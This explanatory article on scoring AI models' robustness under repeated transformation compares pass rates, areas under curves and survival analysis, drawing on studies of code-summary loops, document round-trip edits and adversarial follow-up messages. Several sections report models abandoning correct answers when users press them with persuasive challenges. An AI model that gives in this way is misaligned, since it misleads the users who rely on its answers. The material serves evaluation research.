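# Robustness scores for AI models under repeated transformation: telling gradual degradation from sudden collapse

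## What do gradual degradation and sudden collapse mean, and why does a pass rate not show them?

Robustness scores for repeated transformation summarise how long an AI model's output stays correct while the model, or somebody using it, keeps reworking that output. Most of these models are large language models, which produce text and program code from written instructions. Much of their work is now done in chains, where each step starts from the output of the last. For example, a model may write code, summarise it and later write new code from the summary, or an office worker may have it edit a document on Tuesday and again on Thursday. An early mistake can therefore carry through many later steps. An ordinary benchmark marks a single answer to each question, so it does not measure this effect.

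Output can deteriorate gradually, with a little more wrong after every step, or it can hold up for a while and then collapse. The difference matters to whoever decides how many steps a model may take before a person checks the result. If the decline is steady, every extra step costs something. If there is a collapse, the steps before it are nearly free and the next one is ruinous, so the useful thing to know is where it lies. (The similar term *model collapse* means something else: *Context Collapse* (2026) uses it for the decline of a generative model that developers train again and again on data from its own earlier versions. In the tests below nobody retrains anything.)

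### A loop from description to code and back

*EvaLooop* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is a simple test of this kind for programming. A model writes a Python function from a short description, and a test suite checks the code. If the code passes, the same model summarises it in plain language, and the summary becomes the description for the next round. The loop stops when the code fails a test, or after ten rounds.

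One task is to check whether a list of numbers forms a full sequence of consecutive integers with no duplicates. In the first round, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote code that compared the length of the list with the distance between its smallest and largest numbers, and so rejected a list such as 1, 2, 2, 3. The model wrote every description after the first itself, with no attacker involved, and by the fifth round the description had become a request to check whether the list "contains an unbroken sequence" from its minimum to its maximum. The new code left out the length check and accepted 1, 2, 2, 3.

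In other tests, someone else supplies the inputs. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses pairs of instructions fixed in advance, one to change a document and one to change it back. For example, the model is told to split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense category, then to merge the files in chronological order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content counts as damage. Ten such round trips make 20 interactions. The instructions don't depend on the model's output, but its earlier errors carry over in the document.

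*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) used a scripted adversary. After a model answered a question correctly, it received up to eight follow-up messages meant to talk it out of the answer, for instance by appealing to experts or to emotion.

Fang and colleagues also tried three one-off rewordings of the original task descriptions, and which model was more robust depended on the rewording. A small coding model from DeepSeek solved 64.6% of the tasks as originally worded, 1.1% with the layout rearranged, and 63.8% with wordy padding added. A larger one from Qwen went from 76.2% to 75.1% with the new layout and to 54.5% with the padding. Fang and colleagues take this as a reason to let each model supply its own inputs, and they call the resulting comparison unbiased, which seems too strong. After the first round, two models in the loop will usually face different descriptions,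 and a model that writes clear summaries makes its own later rounds easier. It may be reasonable for a score to credit that, but the models are then no longer tested on the same inputs.

### Runs, curves and what counts as correct

A *run* is one task that one model carries through successive steps. *Depth* is the number of transformations, turns or steps so far, so depth 0 is the state before any of them. A run fails when its output is wrong by an outside standard, such as a test suite, an answer key or the original document.

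Consistency is a weaker requirement than correctness, because the output only has to agree with the model's earlier output. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a model had to find the unique element in a sorted list. It wrote a search that works only if there is exactly one such element, and in the next round it wrote the same flawed search with different variable names. They argue that IdentityChain, an earlier framework, would give this model a high score because it compares the outputs of successive programs. Under their own rule, the run fails in the first round. The scores in the following sections measure correctness unless otherwise stated.

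A set of runs can be summarized with two curves. The *accuracy curve* gives the share of runs that are correct at each depth, whether or not they failed earlier. The *survival curve* gives the share that have not yet failed, so it can never rise. The curves differ once a run recovers from a failure. Suppose ten runs start out correct and nine stay correct, while the tenth is wrong at depth 3 and correct again from depth 4 onward. The accuracy curve is at 100% up to depth 2, drops to 90% at depth 3, and returns to 100% at depth 4. The survival curve falls to 90% at depth 3 and stays there.

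Scores sometimes rise in real data. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 edit documents of about 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), its average score rose from 79.3 after 14 interactions to 79.9 after 16. The documents were the same at both points, so some of them must have moved back towards the original. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also reports a rise in average success across ten models, from 50.5% on long tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. But the very long tasks are different tasks, so that rise need not mean that any run recovered.

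An error early in a run may also affect later steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared accuracy at turn 100 across conversation histories with different shares of mistakes, and found it was much higher when the history had none. (Past errors did not lower the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reason before they answer.) Accuracy at depth 100 therefore combines runs with and without earlier errors. To exclude runs with earlier errors, one can measure the *hazard*, which is the chance of failing at a given depth among runs that have not failed before it.

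A run that is still correct when the test ends is *censored*. Its failure depth is unknown, and any failure would come after the last step tested. Such runs are censored after ten rounds in the loop of Fang and colleagues, and after eight follow-ups in the conversations of Li and colleagues.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who write about collapse use "sudden" in at least three senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

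A *plunge* is a sharp loss of quality within one run. Detecting one requires a *graded score*, a number between 0 and 1 (or 0 and 100) for how much of the output is still right. Laban and colleagues used such a score and counted a critical failure whenever a document lost at least ten points in a single round trip. These failures made up between 81% and 97% of all the points lost, depending on the model. Most round trips therefore did little damage, while in a few a document typically lost 10 to 30 points or more. The better models had critical failures later and in fewer interactions, but they were no better at avoiding small errors. Because a round trip consists of two edits and only the end result is scored, a plunge could in principle be two moderate losses in a row.

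Decline within a run can also be slow. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found that code structure worsened in 77% of runs by coding agents, which are models that work on a program over many steps. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. Badly structured code can still pass its tests, so this decline can continue for a long time while the pass rate stays perfect.

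A *cliff* is a depth at which many tasks fail together. A single run can't show one, because identifying a cliff requires comparing when different tasks fail. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted several curve shapes to 36 combinations of model and task type. Geometric decay, in which the success rate shrinks by the same proportion with every step, fit best in 28 of them. The other eight looked like a threshold or cliff, with strong models near perfect up to some critical length.

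An *unprovoked failure* is one where the input hardly changed and the model failed anyway. Fang and colleagues present the consecutive-integers task as an example because, in their view, the fifth-round description meant the same as the original. A strict reader might disagree, since the list 1, 2, 2, 3 does contain an unbroken sequence from 1 to 3. If the new description allows duplicates, the code followed it correctly and the error is in the summary. A clearer example is a task whose original description suggests using regular expressions, a standard tool for matching text. A reworded version from the loop omits the hint but keeps the goal, and 14 of 30 strong models solved the original but failed the rewording. The researchers had picked out rewordings that made several models fail, so this figure doesn't show how common such failures are. Unprovoked failure is the hardest of the three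 meanings to measure because somebody has to judge how much a change in wording matters.

A failure can be sudden in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose 50 tasks each fail without provocation, five at every depth from 1 to 10. The group then declines steadily, with no cliff. Or suppose a document edit is so difficult that every model ruins every document at depth 6. The documents all plunge at the same depth, which produces a cliff, but the difficulty of the edit provoked it.

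### Smooth curves from abrupt failures

Under pass/fail scoring, the first of these meanings no longer distinguishes one failing run from another. A run is marked 1 until it is marked 0, so every failing run's score drops in a single step, however slowly the underlying text or code was decaying. A smooth group curve therefore shows only that different tasks failed at different depths, and isn't evidence that anything declined smoothly.

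Graded scores reduce this problem, but averaging can bring it back. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs lost ten points or more in a single round trip at least once. Yet the model's mean score fell gradually, from 94.3 after two interactions to 89.3, 85.4 and 82.0, and ended at 71.5 after 20. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in a store that an agent writes for itself, reports a more extreme case. In one setting, almost all of the 220 runs of the same loop ended at one of two extremes and only 3.6% ended in between, so the average describes almost none of them.

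Psychologists studying learning met the same problem, with curves that rise instead of fall. *Slow or sudden* traces warnings about it to the 1930s. The average over a group of animals suggests slow improvement, but many of the animals go from novice to expert quite quickly. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts the psychologist William Estes's general version of the point. A given average curve can arise from an infinite variety of individual curves, so the average cannot show how the individuals learned.

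A pass rate leaves out even more, because it is usually a single point on the curve. Its common form is *pass@1*, the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds. If it is reported for depth 0, it leaves out everything that happens afterwards. A score from slightly further along can also mislead. In the document test, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two interactions, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. A stricter measure, *pass^k*, is the chance that all of k repeated attempts succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds 80% of the time, three in a row succeed about 51% of the time. But these attempts repeat the same task at the same depth, so *pass^k* doesn't show what further transformations would do.

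The *accuracy drop* is accuracy before transformation minus accuracy after it, so it doesn't measure how accuracy changed in between. In the document test, every model starts with an intact document, worth 100 points. GPT 5 ended at 48.3 and o3, an older OpenAI model, at 48.2, so their drops are nearly equal. But GPT 5 still had 91.5 points after the first round trip, against 85.2 for o3, and 62.1 against 58.1 at the halfway mark. Someone who needed only one or two edits would have had a reason to prefer GPT 5 that the drop doesn't show.

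Fang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both make this complaint about conventional scores. Li and colleagues point out that a static total does not distinguish a model that fails at once from one that holds for many turns and then fails. Pass/fail marking would still show the timing if the pass rate were measured at every depth. The timing is lost when only one depth, or the difference between two, is reported.

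In an invented example, which the following sections use to compare scores, three models each attempt the same 100 tasks over ten rounds. Every model gets all the tasks right at the start, and no task recovers once it has failed, so the accuracy curve and the survival curve coincide. Model A loses five tasks in every round. Model B loses none through round 4, 25 in each of rounds 5 and 6, and none after that. Model C loses 50 in the first round and none after that. All three finish with a pass rate of 50% and an accuracy drop of 50 percentage points.

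| Tasks correct at round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Model B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model C | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

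## What does an area under the curve keep, and what does it hide?

The area under the curve (AUC) is the average height of an accuracy or survival curve up to a chosen depth. (Many papers use the same abbreviation for the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier separates two classes and has nothing to do with depth.) If S(d) is the share of tasks correct at depth d and the test stops at depth D, the simplest version is:

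AUC = [S(1) + S(2) + … + S(D)] / D

Dividing by D keeps the score between 0 and 1 however long the test is. The sum leaves out depth 0.

The area under the curve, taken as the average over rounds 1 to 10, is 0.725 for both models A and B and 0.50 for model C. It therefore distinguishes C from the other two, which the final pass rate and the accuracy drop don't, but it doesn't show that A declines steadily while B collapses suddenly.

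A task that fails in round 1 and never recovers counts as a failure in all ten rounds, so it lowers the area ten times as much as a task that first fails in round 10. If no task recovers, the area depends only on how many tasks fail and the average round in which they fail. A and B tie because each loses 50 tasks, at an average round of 5.5. A's failures are spread over ten rounds and B's over two, but this difference doesn't affect the area. A model that lost no tasks through round 5 and then 55 in round 6 would also score 0.725.

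A deep dip with a quick recovery can also have the same area as a shallow dip that lasts much longer. Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) point this out in *RESMETRIC*, which describes a software tool for measuring how systems cope with disruptions.

The tie between A and B also depends on where the test stops. If it stops at round 5, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.95, although both have 75 tasks correct at that point. If it runs to round 20, with A still losing five tasks a round and B holding at 50, A scores 0.475 and B about 0.61. The two tie at rounds 9 and 10, so a reported area is incomplete without the round at which the test stopped.

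### Trapezoids, weights and starting accuracy

Many researchers join neighbouring points with straight lines and add up the trapezoids underneath. If the points include depth 0, this adds (S(0) − S(D)) / 2D to the plain average, so the models that lost the most by the end gain the most. In the example, it adds 0.025 to every score. If the trapezoids start at round 1 instead, rounds 1 and 10 count half as much as the others, and A comes out ahead of B by 0.003, a tiny difference that would still put A first on a leaderboard.

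Uneven spacing between checks can distort a plain average. With checks only at rounds 1, 2, 5 and 10, the average is 0.775 for A and 0.813 for B, because half the checks fall before B has lost anything. The trapezoidal rule corrects some of this distortion by giving more weight to points with wide gaps around them.

Evaluators can also choose the weights deliberately. Koenig and colleagues' tool has options that give recent measurements more weight, which makes sense for a system that is running now. The ranking of A and B depends on the weights because their curves cross. B is ahead in rounds 1 to 4 and A in rounds 6 to 9.

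| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, rounds 1–10 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.500 |
| Plain average, rounds 1–5 | 0.850 | 0.950 | 0.500 |
| Trapezoids, rounds 0–10 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.525 |
| Trapezoids, rounds 1–10 | 0.725 | 0.722 | 0.500 |
| Weights rising from 1 to 10 | 0.650 | 0.614 | 0.500 |
| Weights falling from 10 to 1 | 0.800 | 0.836 | 0.500 |

If one model's curve is at least as high as another's at every depth, no set of positive weights can give the first model a lower score. C's curve is never above A's or B's, so C comes last in every row.

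All three models start at 100%, which real models seldom do. Without adjusting for starting accuracy, a model that starts at 60% and never loses a task scores 0.60, below one that starts at 90% and falls steadily to 50%. Dividing the area by starting accuracy raises the stable model's score to 1. The undivided area measures how much correct work a user gets, and the divided area measures how much of its initial ability the model keeps. Both measures are reasonable, but they can rank models differently.

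*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, to photographs at five levels of severity. For each kind, a classifier's error rates are added up over the five levels and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network. The average of these ratios over the 15 kinds, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, but it also made far fewer errors on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error first, they found negligible improvement from AlexNet to the ResNet family, and possibly a decline, so most of the apparent gain in robustness was a gain in ordinary accuracy.

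Absolute and relative drops can also rank models differently. A model that falls from 90% to 72% loses more points than one that falls from 50% to 38% (18 versus 12), but it keeps a larger share of its original score (80% versus 76%).

### Object detection: an area above 1

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five object detectors, which are models that find and label things in photographs. They rotated, shrank, enlarged or moved an object within its scene, or replaced the background. These tests vary severity instead of depth. Each altered image is made directly from the original, so errors can't build up from one level to the next.

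Their score, the relative area, uses trapezoids to compute the area under the curve over the altered levels, leaving out the unaltered images, then divides it by the detector's average precision on the unaltered images. Average precision is a standard accuracy score that rewards both finding the objects and avoiding false detections. The relative area can exceed 1. When the objects were enlarged, it averaged 1.05 and was above 1 for all five detectors, probably because larger objects are easier to detect. The relative area is therefore not the share of performance that survived, and a gain at one level can cancel a loss at another.

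Rotation had the lowest average, at 0.57. Performance dropped sharply at 45 and 90 degrees, partly recovered near 180, and worsened again towards 270. If these are the dataset's four rotation angles, and the area is calculated in degrees, the trapezoid rule gives 40% of the weight to 180 degrees, where performance had partly recovered, and only 10% to 45 degrees. Treating 270 degrees as the most severe rotation is also odd, because it is the same as a quarter-turn in the other direction.

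The area can also combine different kinds of failure. When the objects shrank, the detectors Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN had almost identical relative areas (0.812 and 0.815), but the number of objects they missed rose by 41% and 168% respectively. Each percentage is relative to the detector's own starting point, so a detector that misses few objects at first can show a large rise. A buyer who worries about missed objects would still want to see those figures next to the area.

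The average also depends on which objects are counted. The 0.57 for rotation covers only the rotated objects. When Zlotnikov and colleagues counted every object in the image, most of which they hadn't altered, the five detectors scored between 0.92 and 0.94. A robustness test with many tasks that models are unlikely to fail would hide failures in the same way.

### Image protection: a survival curve that isn't one

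*PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026) studied two ways of protecting images before their owners publish them. A watermark hides a message that the owner can read back later. A perturbation is a faint pattern meant to disrupt AI editing tools. The researchers put protected images through chains of four edits and measured the protection after each edit.

Tang and Bharati divide the measurement at each depth by its value before any edit and call the result a protection survival ratio. They then use the trapezoidal rule to compute the area under the curve from depth 0 to depth 4. Despite the name, the curve tracks average effectiveness, not the time to first failure. A ratio of 0.5 could mean that every image kept half its protection, or that half the images kept all of it and the rest kept none. The ratio can also exceed 1, although Tang and Bharati state that it lies between 0 and 1. In their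 single-edit results for a perturbation method called AdvDM, the measurement rises from 0.872 before editing to 0.880 after blurring, a ratio of about 1.01.

For perturbations, it isn't clear that a larger area is better. The measurement is how similar the edited image is to the original, and the tables of single-edit results mark lower similarity as stronger protection. Yet Tang and Bharati interpret a larger area as stronger robustness. Unprotected images also drift. After four edits, their similarity to the original was about 0.49 in chains with one type of edit and 0.64 in mixed chains. Tang and Bharati therefore also report the gap between unprotected and protected images after the same edits. This gap was consistently positive, and it seems to me easier to interpret than the area.

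Watermark scores have a clearer direction, because they measure the share of the message's bits that the owner recovers. But guessing recovers about half of the bits, and after one crop-and-resize, the owner of an image marked with the VINE watermark would recover 50.4%. If the first edit permanently wiped out a watermark, the area over four edits would still be about 0.56. Dividing by the starting value doesn't fix this unless one first subtracts the chance level.

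The share of the total decline that occurs at the first edit may be the study's most useful number for telling gradual from sudden loss. If the decline were steady over four edits, this share would be 25%. In chains with a single type of content edit, it was between 63% and 93% for the four perturbation methods. In mixed chains, which also include simple operations such as blurring, it was between 44% and 52%.

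Tang and Bharati take the lower figures to mean that protection degrades more gradually in mixed chains. But they also found that in chains that began with a simple operation, the curve stayed almost flat until the first content edit and then dropped. That edit comes at different depths in different chains, so averaging these abrupt drops may have produced another smooth curve.

They also tested whether results after one edit predict the area, and found a correlation of only about 0.40. This is weak evidence that the whole curve is necessary, because the analysis centres on four methods, each with a single one-edit value, which leaves few distinct values to correlate with the area.

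### The case against the average certified radius

The most thorough published criticism of an area score comes from work on image classifiers. In randomized smoothing, a system classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image smaller than a certain size can alter it. This size is called the certified radius and equals σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Researchers average the radius over a test set, counting wrong answers as zero. *MACER* (2020), which presents a method for training such classifiers, notes that this average equals the area under the curve (AUC) of accuracy against radius.

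*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field should abandon average certified radius. The proof uses a classifier that always gives the same answer. It is right about every image in one class, and noise never changes its answer, so p, the probability of a correct answer under noise, is 1 for those images. Testing a finite number of noisy copies can't establish that a probability is exactly 1, so the certified radius depends on how many copies are tested (the budget). As the budget grows, the radius for those images grows without limit, and so does the average, even though the classifier gets every other image wrong.

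In practice this would take an enormous number of copies of each input. With the usual 100,000, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ, so the constant classifier would average about 0.38σ on a test set with ten equally sized classes. At σ = 0.5 that is 0.19, far below the 0.56 that Sun and colleagues report for the simplest real training method. The proof shows that the average has no upper limit, but it doesn't show that a useless classifier would win a real comparison with ten classes.

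Their example with two equal classes is more worrying, because the ranking depends on the number of noisy copies, which is a setting of the test. They compare the constant classifier with one that gives the right answer on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The constant classifier scores higher with 50 copies (0.565 to 0.544), lower with 100 (0.750 to 0.756), and higher again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909) and with any larger number.

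The average also rises when a model improves on images that are already easy. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0 (with σ = 1), the same gain as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image. An improvement that leaves p below one half adds nothing to the average.

To find out whether this had affected research, Sun and colleagues built a training method that favours easy images. It discards hard images during training, shows the easier ones more often, and looks for noise that still causes errors on them. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the method had an average radius of 0.760, against 0.757 for the best earlier method and 0.562 for the simplest one, which only adds noise to the training images. But its accuracy was 59.3% at radius zero, against 68.7% for the simplest method, and 23.0% at radius 1.75, against 4.8%. The two accuracy curves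 cross, and the average is higher for the method that does better at large radii.

At σ = 0.5, though, discarding hard images was enough on its own to raise accuracy at every radius where accuracy wasn't zero. At σ = 1, where the method discarded 42% of the training images, this step reduced accuracy at radius zero from 51.5% to 46.8%.

Researchers had been relying on this average in practice. Sun and colleagues examined ten conference papers that customised the classifier and claimed the best results so far. Seven based that claim on the average radius alone, without being better at every radius.

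As a replacement, they suggest reporting the best accuracy at each radius when the budget is fixed, and publishing the whole distribution of p when it varies, so that readers can work out the expected results for other budgets. One classifier then counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at every p above one half. Many pairs will have no winner. At σ = 0.5, for example, their own high-scoring classifier was the worst of those tested for p below 0.75.

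The same reversals can occur with an area over depth. The other problems don't apply, because each round counts equally, so there is no steep gain near p = 1, and the score can't grow without limit. Suppose a model has a constant hazard of 10% in every round. Its area is 0.59 over ten rounds and 0.40 over 20, while C scores 0.50 both times if it keeps its 50 tasks. Lengthening the test therefore raises the relative ranking of a model that loses its hard tasks at once and keeps its easy ones. The proposed remedy also applies, since publishing the accuracy at every depth lets readers see whether the curves cross.

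### Numbers that restore the shape

If there is no room for the whole curve, a few extra numbers recover much of what the area leaves out. The simplest is the largest drop from one round to the next, which is 5 percentage points for A, 25 for B and 50 for C. This number depends on how often the checks happen. If they came only after every second round, it would be 10 for A and 50 for B. With few tasks, chance alone can produce a large drop, so a claim of sudden collapse needs a statistical test.

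Another measure is the depth at which the curve first falls below a threshold. A single threshold can miss the difference between A and B, as 80% does here, but using two thresholds shows how quickly the curve falls from the higher to the lower.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest one-round drop (points) | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| First round below 90% | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| First round below 80% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
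| First round below 60% | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Rounds spent below 90% | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Rounds spent below 60% | 2 | 5 | 10 |

A takes six rounds to get from below 90% to below 60%, and B takes one. C is below both from the first round.

The tool by Koenig and colleagues reports the time spent below a threshold and the number of times the system is below it. On a survival curve, the time below adds no information beyond the crossing depth, because the curve never comes back up. The time below is more useful for accuracy curves, where it distinguishes a model that dips below 80% for one round from one that stays there. The tool also reports the lowest point, which matters when a brief failure would be dangerous, as in Koenig and colleagues' example of a self-driving car whose sensors lose accuracy while it is avoiding an obstacle.

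They recommend using the time below a threshold when the people responsible for a system have already set that threshold. Setting it in advance matters because someone who picks it after seeing the curves can make either model look better. B spends fewer rounds below a threshold of 90%, but A spends fewer below one of 60%.

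## How do survival measures treat the first wrong answer?

Medical researchers use survival analysis, a branch of statistics, to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. When researchers apply it to repeated transformation, they treat the first wrong answer as the death and disregard the rest of the run.

The basic quantity is the hazard, the failure rate among runs that have not failed yet. If h(d) is the hazard at depth d, the survival curve is:

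S(d) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(d))

A run must survive each round to reach the next, so its chance of surviving several rounds is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Model A loses 5 of its 100 tasks in round 1 (a hazard of 5%) and 5 of the remaining 95 in round 2 (5.3%). The share surviving both rounds is 0.95 × 0.947, or 0.90.

| Hazard at round (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
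|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the area under the curve, the hazards distinguish A from B. A's hazard rises slowly from 5% to 9% because each round's five losses come out of a shrinking group. B's hazard is zero except in rounds 5 and 6, so anyone planning a human check of B's work would know to schedule it before round 5.

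Hazards are noisy, though, because each is estimated from a single round, using only the tasks that have not yet failed. Five failures among 55 tasks give a standard error of about four percentage points, so A's rise from 5% to 9% could easily be chance, while B's jump from zero to 25% is too large to explain that way.

A group's hazard can also fall without any task becoming safer, because the fragile tasks fail early and leave the group. C's hazard drops from 50% to zero after the first round, perhaps because half its tasks were bound to fail from the start and the other half were never at risk.

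### Average and median survival

The average number of rounds until failure can't be calculated here, because half of each model's tasks haven't failed when the test stops. Statisticians therefore use *restricted mean survival*, the average number of rounds survived up to the last depth tested. S(d) is the share of runs that survived round d, so this average is the sum of S(1) to S(10), which is ten times the area under the survival curve: 7.25 rounds for A, 7.25 for B and 5 for C. Some software also counts the round in which a run fails, which adds half a round to all three scores because half of each model's tasks fail. Restricted mean survival is easier to explain than an area, but it contains the same information, so it can't separate A from B either.

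Median survival is the first depth at which no more than half the runs survive. It is 10 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C, so it distinguishes A from B. But if one more task had survived all ten rounds for each model, all three medians would be listed as "more than 10".

### Runs that stop early

In this example, every surviving run is censored at the same depth, so the survival curve is a simple count. But runs often stop at different depths, for instance because some tasks have fewer steps or the budget runs out. Suppose two of ten runs fail in round 1, four stop after round 2 while still correct, and two of the remaining four fail in round 3. Survival after round 3 is 60% if the four stopped runs count as survivors, 20% if they count as failures, and 33% if the evaluator excludes them.

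The Kaplan-Meier estimate includes each run up to the last depth at which it was tested. For each depth, it calculates the fraction of runs still under test that did not fail, then multiplies these fractions together across depths. Here that gives 0.8 × 1 × 0.5, or 40%.

This is only right if the runs that stopped would have gone on to fail at the same rate as the runs that continued. In *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate survival models, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this assumption random censoring and complain that papers rarely state or defend it. The assumption would be wrong if runs stopped because the text had grown too long for the model to read, since those runs may be the closest to breaking down. The data usually can't show whether it holds, because nobody saw what the stopped runs would have done. Stopping every run at the same depth avoids the problem.

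Survival measures are also hard to estimate when failures are very rare. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studies how many responses a model must generate before one of them is unsafe. According to the paper, a well-behaved model may produce no unsafe response in any practical number of samples. Almost every run is then censored, meaning that it ends before an unsafe response appears, so the median number of responses before failure cannot be estimated.

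### Nine models under eight challenges

The study by Li and colleagues is the most detailed application of these methods to conversations. They asked nine language models 700 questions from 39 academic subjects, at levels from elementary school to professional. They then challenged the models in eight ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a message that appeared to agree with the model but named a wrong answer. The data cover 36,951 turns.

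Keeping only conversations that began with a correct answer makes sense because a model can't abandon a correct answer it never gave, but it makes models harder to compare. A weak model's survival curve covers only the questions it could answer, which are probably easier than those covered by a strong model's curve. Restricting the comparison to questions that all nine models answered correctly would fix this.

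They are mainly interested in predicting failure from features of the conversation, such as the subject, the difficulty, the language model and how much the user's messages change. They compared two main families of statistical model.

A Cox model starts with a baseline hazard for each turn and multiplies it by a fixed factor for each feature. A feature that doubles the hazard at turn 1 also doubles it at turn 8. An accelerated failure time model instead stretches or shrinks the time to failure. With a factor of 0.5, a conversation that would have lasted six turns lasts three. Using this model also requires assuming a general shape for the distribution of failure times, such as the Weibull curve.

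The Cox model assumes that each feature's effect stays constant over the turns. Li and colleagues tested this assumption, and the test rejected it for abrupt changes between messages (p = 0.032 in the simpler version of the model and 0.021 in the fuller one). They therefore rely mainly on the accelerated failure time models, which also predicted better on held-out conversations.

### What the prediction scores can show

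The best accelerated failure time models reached a C-index of 0.874, compared with 0.861 for the simpler Cox model. The C-index is the share of conversation pairs that the statistical model put in the right order, counting only pairs in which one conversation is known to have failed before the other. Random guessing would score 0.5.

The C-index measures only whether a model predicts failures in the right order. As Lillelund and colleagues point out, a model that predicts every failure at twice its true time still ranks every pair correctly. A high C-index therefore doesn't show that a failure predicted for round 3 will happen near round 3, or that about 20% of cases with a predicted risk of 20% will fail. Lillelund and colleagues also reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that about 72% used measures that didn't match their stated aims. The C-index was the most common measure.

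The C-index also doesn't measure how robust the language models are. A forecaster could get a high C-index on nine models that all give in almost immediately, as long as it predicted which would give in first. Because Li and colleagues pooled the nine models and included the model's identity as an input to the forecaster, some of the 0.874 may reflect that some models are more robust than others.

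Li and colleagues also report the integrated Brier score, which does check the predicted probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted chance of survival and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for failure), averaged over conversations. The integrated version averages this over the rounds, and lower is better. It was about 0.18 for the accelerated failure time models, which Li and colleagues call "exceptional calibration", and 0.34 for the Cox models.

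That seems too generous. Predicting a 50% chance for every conversation in every round would score 0.25. The Cox models did worse than this from round 3 onwards, so they are a weak baseline. Even the Weibull accelerated failure time model did slightly worse than 0.25 in rounds 3 and 4 (0.255 and 0.267). Its good average comes from the first two rounds and the last three, especially round 8, where it scored 0.027 and the log-normal version scored 0.000.

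A score of 0.000 would normally mean that the forecaster correctly predicted, with near certainty, which conversations would survive all eight challenges. That is hard to believe given the results of a related test described below. In that test, 52 of 140 conversations survived, and a warning system built on the Weibull version raised alarms for a fifth of the survivors and missed a quarter of the failures.

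The more likely explanation is the treatment of censored conversations. A common way of correcting the Brier score for censoring counts only conversations that have failed by a given round and conversations observed beyond it. Conversations censored at round 8 belong to neither group at that round, so the round 8 score includes only failures, and a forecast that everything will fail gets a perfect score. Code that recorded the censored conversations as failures in round 8 would have the same effect.

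This could also explain some of the Cox models' poor result in that round (about 0.45), since they would score worse for predicting survival when the data contained no survivors. Without round 8, the averages are about 0.20 for the Weibull model and 0.33 for the Cox models, so the accelerated failure time models still perform clearly better. But if the code also left censored conversations out of the earlier rounds, those figures have the same problem.

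### Does gradual drift protect a conversation?

The study claims that abrupt drift is catastrophic while cumulative drift is protective. If true, this would matter a great deal for telling gradual degradation from sudden collapse, because it would mean that models can adapt to large changes if they arrive slowly.

Prompt-to-prompt drift measures how far the user's latest message is in meaning from the one before. Software turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the distance between the two lists. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, this drift raised the hazard about 4.7 times in the Cox model and cut the expected length of the conversation to about 15% of what it would otherwise be in the accelerated failure time model.

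These effects are large, but the follow-up messages come from a stock of eight, so the drift depends largely on which message follows which. A message that names a specific wrong answer may differ more from the one before it and also be more persuasive. The listed features include message length but not message type. Abrupt drift may well do harm, but this design can't separate its effect from that of a more persuasive message.

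Cumulative drift is the sum of all the prompt-to-prompt drifts so far. Each drift is zero or more, so the sum never falls, and longer conversations have more turns to add to it. If every message differs from the last by 0.5 and drift has no effect on failure, a conversation that fails at the second challenge has accumulated 1.0, and one that survives all eight has accumulated 4.0. More drift would then go with longer survival, even though drift has no effect on failure.

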